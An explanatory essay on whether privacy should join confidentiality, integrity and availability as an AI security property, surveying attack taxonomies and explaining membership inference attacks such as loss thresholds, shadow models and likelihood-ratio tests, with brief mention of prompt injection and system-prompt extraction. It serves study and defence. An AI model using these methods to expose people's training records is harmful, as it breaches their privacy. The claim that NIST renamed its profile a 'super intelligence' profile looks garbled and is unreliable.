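# Whether privacy should be a fourth pillar of AI security alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability

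## What do confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy mean for a machine learning system?

Information security is the practice of protecting information and the systems that hold it from people who would read, change or block it without authorization. Specialists usually define it by three properties, confidentiality, integrity and availability, which they call the CIA triad. The grouping goes back to a 1972 report by James Anderson, and Steve Lipner coined the abbreviation around 1986.

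A trained model can retain traces of its training records, and people who are allowed to query the model but not to read those records can sometimes recover parts of them. Some researchers therefore list privacy as a fourth security property alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability. Others replace confidentiality with privacy, and still others hold that confidentiality already covers privacy. Much of the disagreement is about what the four terms mean.

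### The triad and how organisations use it

Confidentiality means that nobody obtains information without authorisation. Integrity means that nobody alters or steers data, models or outputs without authorisation. Availability means that the system works for its legitimate users when they need it. An employee who reads a colleague's salary file without permission breaches confidentiality, and one who edits it without permission breaches integrity. A flood of junk requests that takes the payroll system down on payday causes a failure of availability.

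Organisations use the triad mainly to decide how much protection a system needs, and the US federal government has an unusually explicit method for this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the security standards for federal agencies, sets out half of the method in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004). For each type of information it holds, an agency separately rates how bad a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability would be. The rating is low if the loss would have a limited adverse effect on the agency's operations, its assets or individuals, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. When the harm is to people, the step from moderate to high is large, and NIST's examples of high-rated harm are loss of life and life-threatening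 injury. Loss of privacy has no rating of its own and appears only in a footnote, as one of the harms that a breach may do to individuals.

Most systems hold several types of information, and a system's rating for each property is the highest among them. One of NIST's examples is a power plant that supplies a military installation. Its sensor data need no confidentiality but rate high for integrity and availability, while its routine administrative files rate low on all three. The system therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a breach could also disclose information about the control system.

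The other half of the method, in NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, turns the three ratings into one. If $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the system's ratings, its overall impact level is

$$L = \max(C, I, A)$$

The power plant is therefore a high-impact system. The agency uses this level to select one of three baselines, which are ready-made sets of controls such as access rules, audit logs and backup plans, and then tailors the baseline to its circumstances. NIST says it uses the highest rating because a compromise of one property usually ends up affecting the others. But this means a system that rates high only for availability starts from the same baseline as one that rates high only for confidentiality, and the overall level doesn't show which property determined it.

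### A hospital's model and its parts

Suppose a hospital network trains a model on past patients' records to estimate how likely a discharged patient is to be readmitted within thirty days. The network lets clinicians at partner clinics query the model about their own patients. These clinicians are authorised to query the model but not to see the records it was trained on.

The past patients' records are the training data. Each contains some inputs (age, diagnoses, medication, earlier admissions) and a known outcome, namely whether the patient came back. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Training is a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the formula's results fit the known outcomes well. Write $x_i$ for the inputs of patient $i$, $y_i$ for the outcome, and $f_\theta$ for the formula with parameters $\theta$. In the standard set-up, training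 looks for the parameters that make the average error over all $n$ patients small:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on a single patient. A query is a new patient's $x$, and the output is $f_{\hat{\theta}}(x)$, say a risk of 23 per cent.

Every past patient contributes a term to that sum and so can influence the parameters. Together, these influences mostly produce general patterns, such as that people with heart failure return more often than people with a broken wrist. Memorisation is a model's retention of details of particular training records, beyond such patterns. The record of a patient with a rare combination of illnesses is an obvious candidate for memorisation, since few other records shift the parameters in the same direction.

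Conventional safeguards do not protect this part of the system well. *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (d'Aliberti, Gronberg and Kovba, 2024) points out that encryption, firewalls and access control protect data in storage and in transit. But somebody normally has to decrypt data to use them, and both training a model and answering queries are uses. The network can keep its archive secure and still answer queries from a model with traces of the archive in its parameters.

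### What the triad requires of the hospital

Confidentiality requires the network to decide who may access which information. Only the network's own staff may see past patients' records. The details that clinics send with their queries and the logs that the service keeps also need protection, and the network may want to keep the model's parameters secret. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on engineering software with machine learning components, adds that a person can gain access indirectly, by inferring something about the training data from the model's predictions. Ordinary databases have this problem in a milder form. The chapter treats a ban on such inference as an ordinary confidentiality requirement.

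Integrity can also be violated indirectly. Only the network's data team should be able to change the records, the outcomes or the parameters. But if partner clinics report their readmissions and the network trains the next version of the model on those reports, a clinic could shift the model without accessing the database. *Security and Privacy* gives the example of an image-sharing site whose users report harmless pictures until the moderation model treats such pictures as violent.

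Availability requires that a clinician can get a score while the patient is still on the ward. A crashed server fails this requirement. On the chapter's reading, so does a model that somebody has made too inaccurate to be useful, even if it answers every query promptly. This broader meaning is reasonable, but it makes availability harder to distinguish from integrity, because the usual way to ruin a model's accuracy is to tamper with its training data.

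Researchers have names for the main attacks on such a system.

| Attack | Definition | In the hospital network |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data | A clinician works out that a neighbour was once a patient of the network |
| Training data extraction | Recovering training records, whole or in part, from a model | A clinician pieces together part of a past patient's record from many risk scores |
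| Attribute inference | Deducing an undisclosed fact about a person from other information | An analyst deduces a drinking problem from a medication list and a risk score |
| Model extraction | Copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it | A software vendor sends thousands of queries and fits its own model to the answers |
| Poisoning | Changing or adding training data so that the trained model serves the attacker | A clinic files false readmission reports, which go into the next round of training |
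| Adversarial example | An input with a slight alteration that makes the model get it wrong | A clinic changes one billing code to push a patient's score under the threshold for follow-up care |

Attribute inference requires no leak from the training data. *Security and Privacy* mentions models that predict a customer's pregnancy from her purchases, sometimes before she knows herself. The shop may have properly obtained all the purchase data used in the prediction.

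To make an adversarial example, an attacker starts from an ordinary input $x$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta) = o$, where $o$ is the output the attacker wants. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate which small changes move the output fastest. Without them, the attacker can still query the model repeatedly and keep the changes that move the score toward $o$, but this is slower. Keeping the parameters secret is therefore a confidentiality measure that also protects integrity. NIST used this kind of dependence to justify the single impact level.

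Poisoning can be an attack on availability or integrity, depending on the attacker's goal. *Security and Privacy* counts it against availability when the attacker wants the model to be bad at everything, and against integrity when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer for one particular input. The technique may be the same in both cases.

### Three meanings of privacy

Privacy is harder to pin down than any part of the triad, because people use the word for at least three things.

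Privacy in its narrowest sense means the secrecy of personal facts. *Security and Privacy* defines it as the ability to keep information hidden from others, though the chapter adds that privacy also depends on deliberate choices about what data to gather and how to use them. In the narrow sense, privacy looks much like confidentiality restricted to information about people.

A second tradition treats privacy as control. d'Aliberti and colleagues define it as "control over the extent, timing, and circumstances of sharing personal information", whereas confidentiality protects anything sensitive that one party has entrusted to another. A drug formula can be confidential without being private to anyone. Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Data Security*, draw a similar distinction for machine learning readers, in which confidentiality is mostly about data that an organisation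 owns and privacy about the person the data describe. Encryption and access control can keep a patient's record secret as well as they keep a trade secret. But privacy also includes rules about what data an organisation may collect, with whom it may share them, and what it must tell the person, and encryption does not settle these questions.

The third meaning is appropriate flow. Its best-known version is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, which holds that information should move according to the norms of the setting it came from. Broadly, privacy in this sense means that organisations collect, infer, use and pass on information about a person only in ways appropriate to that person. Such norms may require strict secrecy in one setting and free circulation in another. For example, a patient's medical chart should be available to their surgeon but not to their landlord.

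The broad sense of privacy imposes a duty on the hospital network as well as on intruders. Patients gave their histories to get treatment, and using them to plan discharges better is arguably close enough to that purpose. Selling risk scores to employers is not, and would be wrong even if the network's management had signed a contract authorising every access. That contract would not violate confidentiality, integrity or availability, as long as the employers are authorised recipients, the scores are genuine and the service stays up.

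The case for a fourth property depends heavily on how privacy is defined. Privacy adds little to confidentiality if it means keeping personal facts secret. It adds much more if it means the appropriate flow of personal information, but much of that addition concerns the conduct of the system's owner, and security engineers have traditionally worked for the owner.

### An earlier attempt to extend the triad

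Other additions to confidentiality, integrity and availability were proposed before privacy. In 1998 the security specialist Donn Parker suggested three: possession or control, authenticity, and utility. A common example of losing possession is the theft of a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN. As long as the thief doesn't open the envelope, the PIN remains confidential, but the owner has lost control of the card and PIN. A loss of utility occurs when a company encrypts its own files and then loses the key. The files are still there, secret and unaltered, but the company can't use them.

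Privacy was not among Parker's six properties. He required each property to be atomic, meaning that it did not break down into further parts, and he allowed no two to overlap. Privacy would have trouble meeting either condition. Privacy in the sense of appropriate flow has obvious parts (collection, inference, use and disclosure), and privacy in any sense overlaps with confidentiality, since a thief who reads a patient's chart violates both. The US legal definition of confidentiality, as quoted by NIST, mentions personal privacy.

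It is unclear whether a new property should have to meet so strict a standard. Security professionals still dispute the merits of Parker's list, and the triad has stayed in use even though the boundaries between its own properties are unclear, as the useless-but-running model shows. One could object that NIST concedes only that a breach of one of the three tends to cause a breach of another, which is compatible with clear definitions. The envelope example provides a less strict test than Parker's full standard, requiring only a clear case in which the new property fails while all the old ones hold.

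### Three questions in one

Whether privacy should be a fourth pillar is really three questions, and they can have different answers.

One good case like the envelope would be enough to show that privacy can fail while the triad holds, because this is a conceptual question. The contract with the employers looks like such a case, though a defender of the triad can reply that the network had no right to authorise those recipients, so confidentiality failed after all. The network could also underpay its nurses without breaching confidentiality, integrity or availability, and nobody concludes that fair pay is a security property. Anyone who wants to add privacy to the list must therefore also show that it belongs to security.

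A fourth class is worth adding to a classification of attacks if it makes the classification more useful. *Security and Privacy* puts the recovery of training data under confidentiality. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, lists membership inference as a privacy compromise. Both schemes have a place for such attacks. A separate privacy class could be useful simply by grouping attacks that need the same defences, even if every one of them also breached confidentiality.

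Only evidence about what organisations do can show whether listing privacy changes how people build and test systems, and the federal rating method shows why nobody should assume it does. The hospital's model would probably rate high for integrity, because a false score could lead the hospital to send home a patient whose life is in danger. Its overall level would then be high regardless of its other ratings. Adding a privacy rating $P$ would change the formula to $\max(C, I, A, P)$, which gives a different result only when $P$ is higher than the other three ratings. Instead of adding such a rating, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) keeps the three security baselines, one for each impact level, and adds a single privacy baseline that applies to systems at any level. Federal agencies must implement a minimum set of controls from NIST's catalogue, but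 no law requires them to use the privacy baseline.

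## Who proposed a fourth property, and how do today's frameworks classify privacy?

In 2011, privacy became a third type of violation in the early taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, alongside integrity and availability. The taxonomy did not include confidentiality. In 2016, a different group proposed privacy as a fourth property alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability.

### From two violations to three

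Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built the early taxonomy of attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors, programs that learn to tell hostile input from harmless input. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified each attack by whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only probes the finished model, whether the target is one particular input or a broad class of inputs, and whether the attack violates integrity or availability.

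Both violations are misclassifications. The true label $y$ is 1 for hostile input and 0 for harmless input, and $f(x)$ is the label the classifier assigns. An integrity attack gets hostile input past the filter ($f(x)=0$ when $y=1$). An availability attack usually makes the filter block so much harmless input ($f(x)=1$ when $y=0$) that the filter becomes unusable.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) kept these two violations and sorted attacks into eight classes, with two options for each of the three features. In one example, a spammer wants to get the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" past a filter. The spammer first sends innocent messages that contain the same words in a different order. A filter that looks only at single words then learns to let the pitch through.

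Confidentiality is missing because these systems protect assets that sit behind the classifier, as a spam filter protects an inbox. Barreno and colleagues knew in 2006 that an attacker might get a learner to reveal its internal state, but they treated secrecy as a way to make the filter harder to evade. They also doubted that keeping the training set secret would help much, because attackers usually know something about the problem already.

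Huang, Joseph and colleagues added privacy to the list in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), which is separate from the 2025 NIST taxonomy of the same title. Three of the five authors had worked on both earlier papers, so the change came between May 2010, when the journal article appeared online without privacy, and October 2011. They define a privacy violation as an adversary obtaining information from the learner, "compromising the secrecy or privacy of the system's users", and later describe it as using the filter's responses to infer confidential information from the training data. They use privacy, secrecy and confidentiality almost as synonyms, and their definition does not depend on whether a flow of information is appropriate.

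Huang and colleagues called privacy violations "qualitatively different" from the other two and discussed them separately. Privacy violations differ because a model can leak data without making an error. A clinician could extract a past patient's record from the hospital network's model even if $f(x)=y$ for every query. Yet the group's formal model of attack and defence is a game that ends by comparing the classifier's labels with the true ones, and a privacy attack can succeed without changing that result.

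Huang and colleagues also reported that researchers had built learning algorithms that protect individual records by adding random noise, and could prove how much protection the noise gave. Huang's group had suspected that randomness would also help against attacks on integrity and availability, but knew of few positive results. This difference is a decent reason to put privacy attacks in their own class, but it isn't a reason to call that class privacy rather than confidentiality.

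### One clause and its consequences

The phrase "fourth property" comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of attacks on machine learning and defences against them. They model attackers' goals using confidentiality, integrity and availability, "adding a fourth property, privacy". They note that attacks on integrity are closely related to attacks on availability in goal and method, as attacks on confidentiality are to attacks on privacy. They don't define privacy at this point or argue that the triad needs it.

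The rest of the paper makes it hard to tell what the fourth property is. In the introduction, Papernot and colleagues use only the triad. They apply confidentiality to both the model and its training data, and treat harm to patients' privacy as a possible result of a breach of confidentiality. When they discuss attackers' goals, they call for confidentiality when the model is valuable intellectual property, such as one used in financial markets, and privacy when the training data is sensitive, such as medical records. This division between the model and the people in its data would be workable.

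But they do not apply the four properties consistently. Just after proposing them, they name only three risks: failures of integrity, availability and privacy. Their table of attacks on trained models has two main headings, integrity and privacy, with membership inference, training data extraction and model extraction listed under privacy. They therefore classify copying a trading firm's model as a confidentiality attack in the text but as a privacy attack in the table.

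Papernot and colleagues were probably using "privacy" as shorthand for every kind of leak. They discuss confidentiality and privacy under one heading and note that attacks on either expose the model or its training data. The slip matters more here than it would in most surveys because the paper is the source of the fourth property, and its own table does not distinguish privacy from confidentiality.

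The symmetry between the two pairs doesn't settle much either. Nobody proposes merging integrity and availability just because poisoning can damage both, so the closeness of privacy and confidentiality is no reason to merge them. But integrity and availability are easy to tell apart by example, as with the edited salary file and the overloaded payroll system, and Papernot and colleagues offer no such pair of examples for confidentiality and privacy.

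### The 2018 version

Two years later the same four authors published a revised version of *SoK* at a European security conference. They kept the fourth property and the symmetry, dropped the sentence about three risks, and added the criterion that the difference between confidentiality and privacy results from the trust model. A trust model specifies which parties are involved in a system and how far each can be trusted. The parties may include the data's owners, the company that builds the system, its users, and outsiders.

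In the hospital example, the network may want to keep the model's parameters confidential from partner clinics it doesn't trust. A clinic that doesn't trust the network may want to keep the patient details in its queries confidential from the network. If the network retrains the model on those details, the clinic will also want to protect them from other clinics that query the new model. Papernot and colleagues call this last kind of protection privacy.

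By this criterion, the same record needs confidentiality against one party and privacy against another. This is an unusual use of the two words, since the patient may be harmed just as badly in either case, but it captures a real difference in how the parties reach the data. The network holds the record itself, while another clinic must infer it from answers it is allowed to receive. A defender of the triad could still describe both as threats to the record's confidentiality, and the paper contains no reply to that objection.

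The revised text also divides attacks more consistently between confidentiality and privacy. The 2016 version referred readers to privacy for attacks that gather evidence about a model, but the 2018 version calls them confidentiality attacks. Papernot and colleagues now describe model extraction mainly as a confidentiality problem, with privacy implications because a copied model may have memorised some of its training data. The table still lists model extraction under privacy.

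One remark in the 2018 version supports the distinction better than the criterion does. Papernot and colleagues observe that an attack on a model's confidentiality is trivial for someone who already has its parameters. That person can still try to find out who was in the training data. If the hospital network published its model, it would deliberately give up the model's confidentiality but still have patients to protect. A security team therefore has good reason to list the two problems separately. However, the problems concern two different assets, the model and the records, and the triad can cover both by applying confidentiality to each.

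In both versions, Papernot and colleagues say that the use of machine learning makes no difference to confidentiality or privacy during training. These depend on who can access the computers that hold the data, which is a traditional access control problem. In their account, a fourth property could therefore be needed only for the trained model and its answers.

Papernot left out the fourth property in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), where he described the classic way of classifying attackers' goals by confidentiality, integrity or availability. He mentioned this approach in passing and did not follow it, so the omission is only weak evidence that he had lost interest in the idea.

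### Adding, replacing and absorbing

Since then, Papernot and colleagues have added privacy to confidentiality, while others use it in place of confidentiality or treat it as part of confidentiality. Some organisations deal with privacy in a separate document.

The NIST taxonomy is the main example of a framework that lists privacy in place of confidentiality. In it, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks into availability violations, integrity violations and privacy compromises. Huang and colleagues used the same three classes in 2011, so privacy did not displace an earlier confidentiality class in this line of work.

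For predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), the NIST privacy class contains membership inference, reconstruction of training data, model extraction and property inference. In property inference, an attacker learns something about the training set as a whole, such as what share of the hospital's patients were smokers. For generative AI, the class is longer and includes leaks from other users' conversations, the compromise of resources connected to the model, and prompt extraction, which is the theft of the standing instructions (the system prompt) that a company gives a language model.

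System prompts and model parameters are not normally information about a person. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that "confidentiality" is the more common word in traditional cybersecurity, but explain that their field tends to use "privacy" as the general term for attacks on a model's confidentiality and attacks that expose training data. Their privacy class is therefore wider than any of the three ordinary meanings of privacy, and could be renamed "confidentiality" with little loss of meaning.

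The NIST taxonomy's fourth type of violation for generative AI is misuse, which covers attacks that get a model to do things its owner has tried to prevent, such as giving instructions for a crime. Prompt injection, in which an attacker uses crafted text to override a model's instructions, can serve several goals, as poisoning can, and appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Misuse is a precedent for extending the triad. Someone who talks a chatbot into writing malware may not have read anything secret or kept anyone else from using the chatbot, though one could argue that steering the model's output violated integrity.

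By contrast, the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) discusses security and privacy together but classifies the threats using only the triad. It puts attacks that infer or reconstruct users' data under confidentiality, then lists model theft as a threat to the secrecy of the model.

The EU AI Act also places privacy attacks under confidentiality, though less neatly. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also lists attacks that technical measures should address where appropriate, including data poisoning, adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks", but the list doesn't mention privacy. Recital 76, in the Act's preamble, gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model. The drafters presumably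 counted it as a confidentiality attack, because nothing else on the list fits. But membership inference fits poorly with the article's general requirement, because it alters nothing and an authorised user may carry it out.

The EU already had a separate data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies alongside the AI Act. Legislators therefore had little reason to put privacy on the Act's list of cybersecurity measures, and its absence is weak evidence of how they thought privacy relates to security.

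The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for developers. Its AI Exchange guide treats leaks of training data and theft of models as losses of confidentiality, and has a separate section on privacy that covers matters such as what an organisation may use data for. Its 2025 *Top 10 for LLM Applications* lists common weaknesses in software built on language models, and does not use security properties as headings. One entry, sensitive information disclosure, covers both personal data and trade secrets. In a separate entry on system prompt leakage, OWASP advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret.

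The Top 10 puts model extraction under "unbounded consumption", alongside attacks that run up the owner's computing bill. The grouping makes sense for defence, because both kinds of attack need a great many queries and a limit on queries helps against both.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover security threats to AI systems in ISO/IEC 27090 and privacy protection in ISO/IEC 27091. They therefore treat privacy as a separate subject rather than as a security property.

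NIST's general guidance also treats privacy separately, although its attack taxonomy includes a privacy class. Its Cybersecurity Framework, a set of goals that organisations use to manage security risks, describes data protection in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, while a separate Privacy Framework covers privacy. NIST is now adapting the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft of the resulting Cyber AI Profile (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) has three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

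The profile is not finished. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller public draft later that year. The catalogue entry for Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026), *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1*, which came out in August, still lists the profile as a draft. The project's page gives its status as "Reviewing Comments" and its new name as NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

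The table below shows how the main schemes classify three attacks. A dash means the scheme predates the attack or does not mention it.

| Scheme | Membership inference | Model extraction | Theft of a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues (2010) | No class | No class of its own; a step towards evading the filter | – |
| Huang and colleagues (2011) | Privacy | A step towards evading the filter | – |
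| Papernot and colleagues (2016 and 2018) | Privacy | Confidentiality in the text, privacy in the table | – |
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025) | Privacy | Privacy, for predictive AI only | Privacy |
| Stanford report (2021) | Confidentiality | Secrecy of the model, next to confidentiality | – |
| EU AI Act | Presumably confidentiality | Presumably confidentiality | – |
| OWASP Top 10 (2025) | Closest to sensitive information disclosure | Unbounded consumption | System prompt leakage |

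### Why one attack has several labels

Model extraction's label varies the most across the table, although nobody disputes what happens in such an attack. The labels differ because the schemes sort attacks by different criteria. The Berkeley group sorted them by the errors they cause in a classifier, so it counted copying a model only as preparation for something else. The NIST taxonomy sorts them by the attacker's goal, and OWASP's Top 10 by the weakness a developer has to fix. Each method can suit its purpose, so different labels need not reflect a disagreement about privacy.

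Membership inference is classified more consistently. The post-2010 schemes that sort attacks by security property all group it with other information leaks, and differ mainly in whether they call that group privacy or confidentiality. This suggests that these attacks form a natural group, but not that the group needs a fourth heading, since most of these schemes have just one heading for leaks.

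Counting the frameworks on each side would not help much either, because they are not independent. Papernot and colleagues based their threat model partly on the work of Barreno and colleagues. The agreement between the NIST taxonomy and Huang and colleagues may likewise reflect the habits of one research community.

The attack taxonomies have a more serious limitation as evidence, because they start from an adversary who wants something the system's owner does not want to give. A hospital network that sells its own risk scores to employers is not attacking its model, so none of these taxonomies covers the sale. The 2018 version of *SoK* comes closest, because it allows for users who distrust the model's owner, but the danger it considers is that the owner will see data users want to hide. The hospital patients gave the network their data willingly and would object to the sale of the scores.

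## How can a model reveal its training data to someone who is allowed to use it?

A model often behaves slightly differently on records it was trained on than on similar records it was not. An authorised user can exploit this difference to find out whose records were in the training data and, with some models, to recover the records themselves.

### Membership inference as a game

Researchers define membership inference as a game so that they can score the attacker. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give a standard version. With the hospital network as the attacker's opponent, it goes like this:

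1. The network draws records at random from a population of patients and trains a model on them.
2. It tosses a coin. On heads, it picks a record from the training set. On tails, it picks a record from the same population that it did not train on.
3. It gives the attacker this record, including the outcome.
4. The attacker queries the model and guesses how the coin landed.

A random guess about whether a record was in the training data is right half the time. Records used in training and records left out come from the same population, so the record alone can't improve the guess. Any accuracy above one half must come from information the model provides.

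The attacker already holds the record and learns only whether it was in the training set, but that fact can be sensitive. Suppose the network trained its model only on patients from its addiction ward, and a clinician's neighbour has since become a patient at the clinic. The clinic's files list the neighbour's diagnoses and medication, and the clinician is allowed to query the model about them. If the answers show that the neighbour was in the training set, the clinician learns that the neighbour was once on the addiction ward. The clinic's copy of the record may differ from the network's, which probably makes the attack harder than it is in the game.

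The game leaves out what a model reveals about people in general. If heart failure patients often return to hospital, anyone can use the model to infer that a heart failure patient has a higher risk of returning, even if that patient was not in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) set this aside because no useful model can avoid it, and measure only what a model reveals about its training records beyond what it reveals about everyone.

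### Guessing from the model's error

The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which is its error on a single record. A common measure is $\ell = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave a patient a 23 per cent risk of returning and the patient returned, the loss is 1.47. If it gave 95 per cent, the loss is 0.05. Training pushes down the losses on the training records, so the attacker picks a threshold $\tau$ and guesses "member" whenever

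$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) < \tau$$

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, worked out how such attacks depend on overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. They define the attacker's advantage as the true-positive rate (the share of members the attacker identifies) minus the false-positive rate (the share of non-members the attacker mistakes for members).

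Suppose the hospital's model correctly predicts whether a patient will return for 95 per cent of training patients and 85 per cent of new ones. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the prediction is right has a true-positive rate of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 85 per cent. The advantage is 10 percentage points, which is exactly the gap in accuracy. More generally, if the loss never exceeds $B$, Yeom and colleagues describe an attack with an advantage of

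$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}[\ell]}{B}$$

An overfitted model therefore always leaks some membership information.

Published accuracy figures can make the attack easier. Suppose another of the network's models predicts how many days a patient will stay, and the network publishes the model's standard error on the patients it was trained on. An attacker can guess "member" whenever the prediction is off by less than the standard error. If the errors follow a bell curve and are typically twice as large for new patients, this rule correctly identifies 68 per cent of members and mislabels 38 per cent of non-members as members.

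A single loss threshold can mislead the attacker, because some records are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. Suppose the model gives a patient with a broken wrist a 3 per cent risk of returning to hospital, and the patient does not return. The loss is only 0.03, so the attacker will guess "member" even if the patient's record was not in the training data.

### Shadow models

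Shokri and colleagues had built a more flexible attack a year earlier. The attacker trains several imitations of the target, called shadow models, on records similar to the target's training data, and so knows which records each one trained on. The attacker then queries each shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of other records, labeling the answers "in" for the training records and "out" for the others. Finally, the attacker trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart and applies it to the target's answers.

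The attacker does not need to know how the target works. Shokri and colleagues attacked models they had trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services, which did not reveal their algorithms, and trained the shadow models through the same services. On models of shopping behaviour trained on 10,000 customers' purchases, the attack had a median accuracy of 94 per cent against Google's service and 74 per cent against Amazon's default settings. Accuracy against Google's service was still 90 per cent when the shadow models were trained only on synthetic data.

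In a test close to the hospital example, they trained a Google model on Texas hospital discharge records, which included diagnoses and causes of injury, to predict a patient's main procedure. The model was right for 66 per cent of the patients in its training data and 51 per cent of others. When the attack guessed that a patient was in the training data, it was right more than 70 per cent of the time for half of the 100 procedures, and more than 85 per cent of the time for over 20 of them. Blind guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because half of the patients tested were in the training data.

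*ML-Leaks* (2018) later described an easier version of the attack, which uses one shadow model instead of many and doesn't require the attacker to know the target model's structure.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Attackers rarely face a pool in which half the people are members. Suppose 100,000 people live in the hospital network's area and 1,000 of them are in the training set. The table compares two attacks on all 100,000.

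| | Broad attack | Selective attack |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 60% | 5% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 0.01% |
| Correct accusations | 600 | 50 |
| Wrong accusations | 39,600 | about 10 |
| Share of accusations that are correct | 1.5% | 83% |
| Average accuracy over members and non-members | 60% | 52.5% |

The broad attack has the better average accuracy, but the attacker learns almost nothing about anyone from it. Before the attack, each person had a 1 per cent chance of being in the training set, and an accusation raises this to 1.5 per cent. The selective attack misses 950 of the 1,000 members, but the attacker can be fairly sure about nearly everyone it picks out. Ranking the attacks by average accuracy therefore puts them in the wrong order, as does ranking them by the advantage that Yeom and colleagues use, which is 20 points for the broad attack and 5 for the selective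 one.

What matters is the ratio of the two rates:

$$\text{odds after an accusation} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

Before either attack, the odds are 1 to 99. The broad attack multiplies them by 1.5 and the selective attack by 500. The same formula can be applied to the Texas results. If 70 per cent of accusations are correct in an evenly split pool, the multiplier is 7/3, and only about 2 per cent of accusations would be correct in the hospital's area. At 85 per cent, the figure would be about 5 per cent. The Texas experiment shows that the model leaked, but not that an attacker could have confidently identified a patient in a large population.

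Carlini and colleagues made this criticism of the whole field. They tested the loss-threshold attack on a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and its average accuracy was about 60 per cent. But of the 1 per cent of images with the lowest losses, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, only 48 per cent were members, so the attack was good only at recognising non-members. They recommend reporting how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent, because they argue that an attack has succeeded if it reliably exposes even a few people in a sensitive dataset.

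### The likelihood-ratio test

Carlini and colleagues also designed an attack to do well by this standard. For each target record, it compares the behavior of models trained on the record with that of models trained without it.

The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the target record and half without it. For each one, the attacker notes the probability $p$ that it gives to the true outcome and converts it to $\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, a scale on which the results roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models that had the record and another to those that did not, then queries the real model and computes

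$$\Lambda = \frac{\text{likelihood of the observed } \phi \text{ if the model trained on the record}}{\text{likelihood of the observed } \phi \text{ if it did not}}$$

The attacker guesses "member" if $\Lambda$ is above a chosen threshold. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other test finds more members at the same false-positive rate. The attack only approximates this ideal test, because it uses one number instead of the whole model.

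Suppose a patient with a rare combination of illnesses came back within thirty days. Shadow models trained without her record give her a risk of about 10 per cent, and those trained with it about 50 per cent. The network's model gives her 45 per cent. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.8, $\Lambda$ is about 22. For the patient with the broken wrist, the two curves almost coincide and $\Lambda$ is close to 1. The loss-threshold attack would have picked the wrist patient as the more likely member of the training data, because his loss is 0.03 and hers is 0.80. Even a ratio of 22 raises a 1 per cent suspicion that someone's record was used only to about 18 per cent, so a careful attacker would accuse only people with much higher ratios.

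The table gives results for four attacks on the photograph model. The third, an earlier attack by Long and colleagues, labels only unusual records as training data and makes no confident prediction about the rest.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% |
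| Unusual records only (Long and colleagues) | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood ratio (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The likelihood-ratio attack found 27.6 per cent of members in a harder task with 100 classes, but only 1.4 per cent in a small language model. It also requires a lot of computation. These experiments used 256 shadow models, although a slightly weaker version lets attackers train all the shadow models before choosing a target. The attack worked equally well when the shadow models shared no training data with the target, but it found fewer members when their data came from a different source.

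According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack at extremely low false-positive rates for someone who sees only a model's outputs. The paper also says that attacks that use only outputs are nearly as effective as those that use the model's parameters. Keeping the parameters secret therefore does little to prevent membership inference, though it helps against adversarial examples and model extraction.

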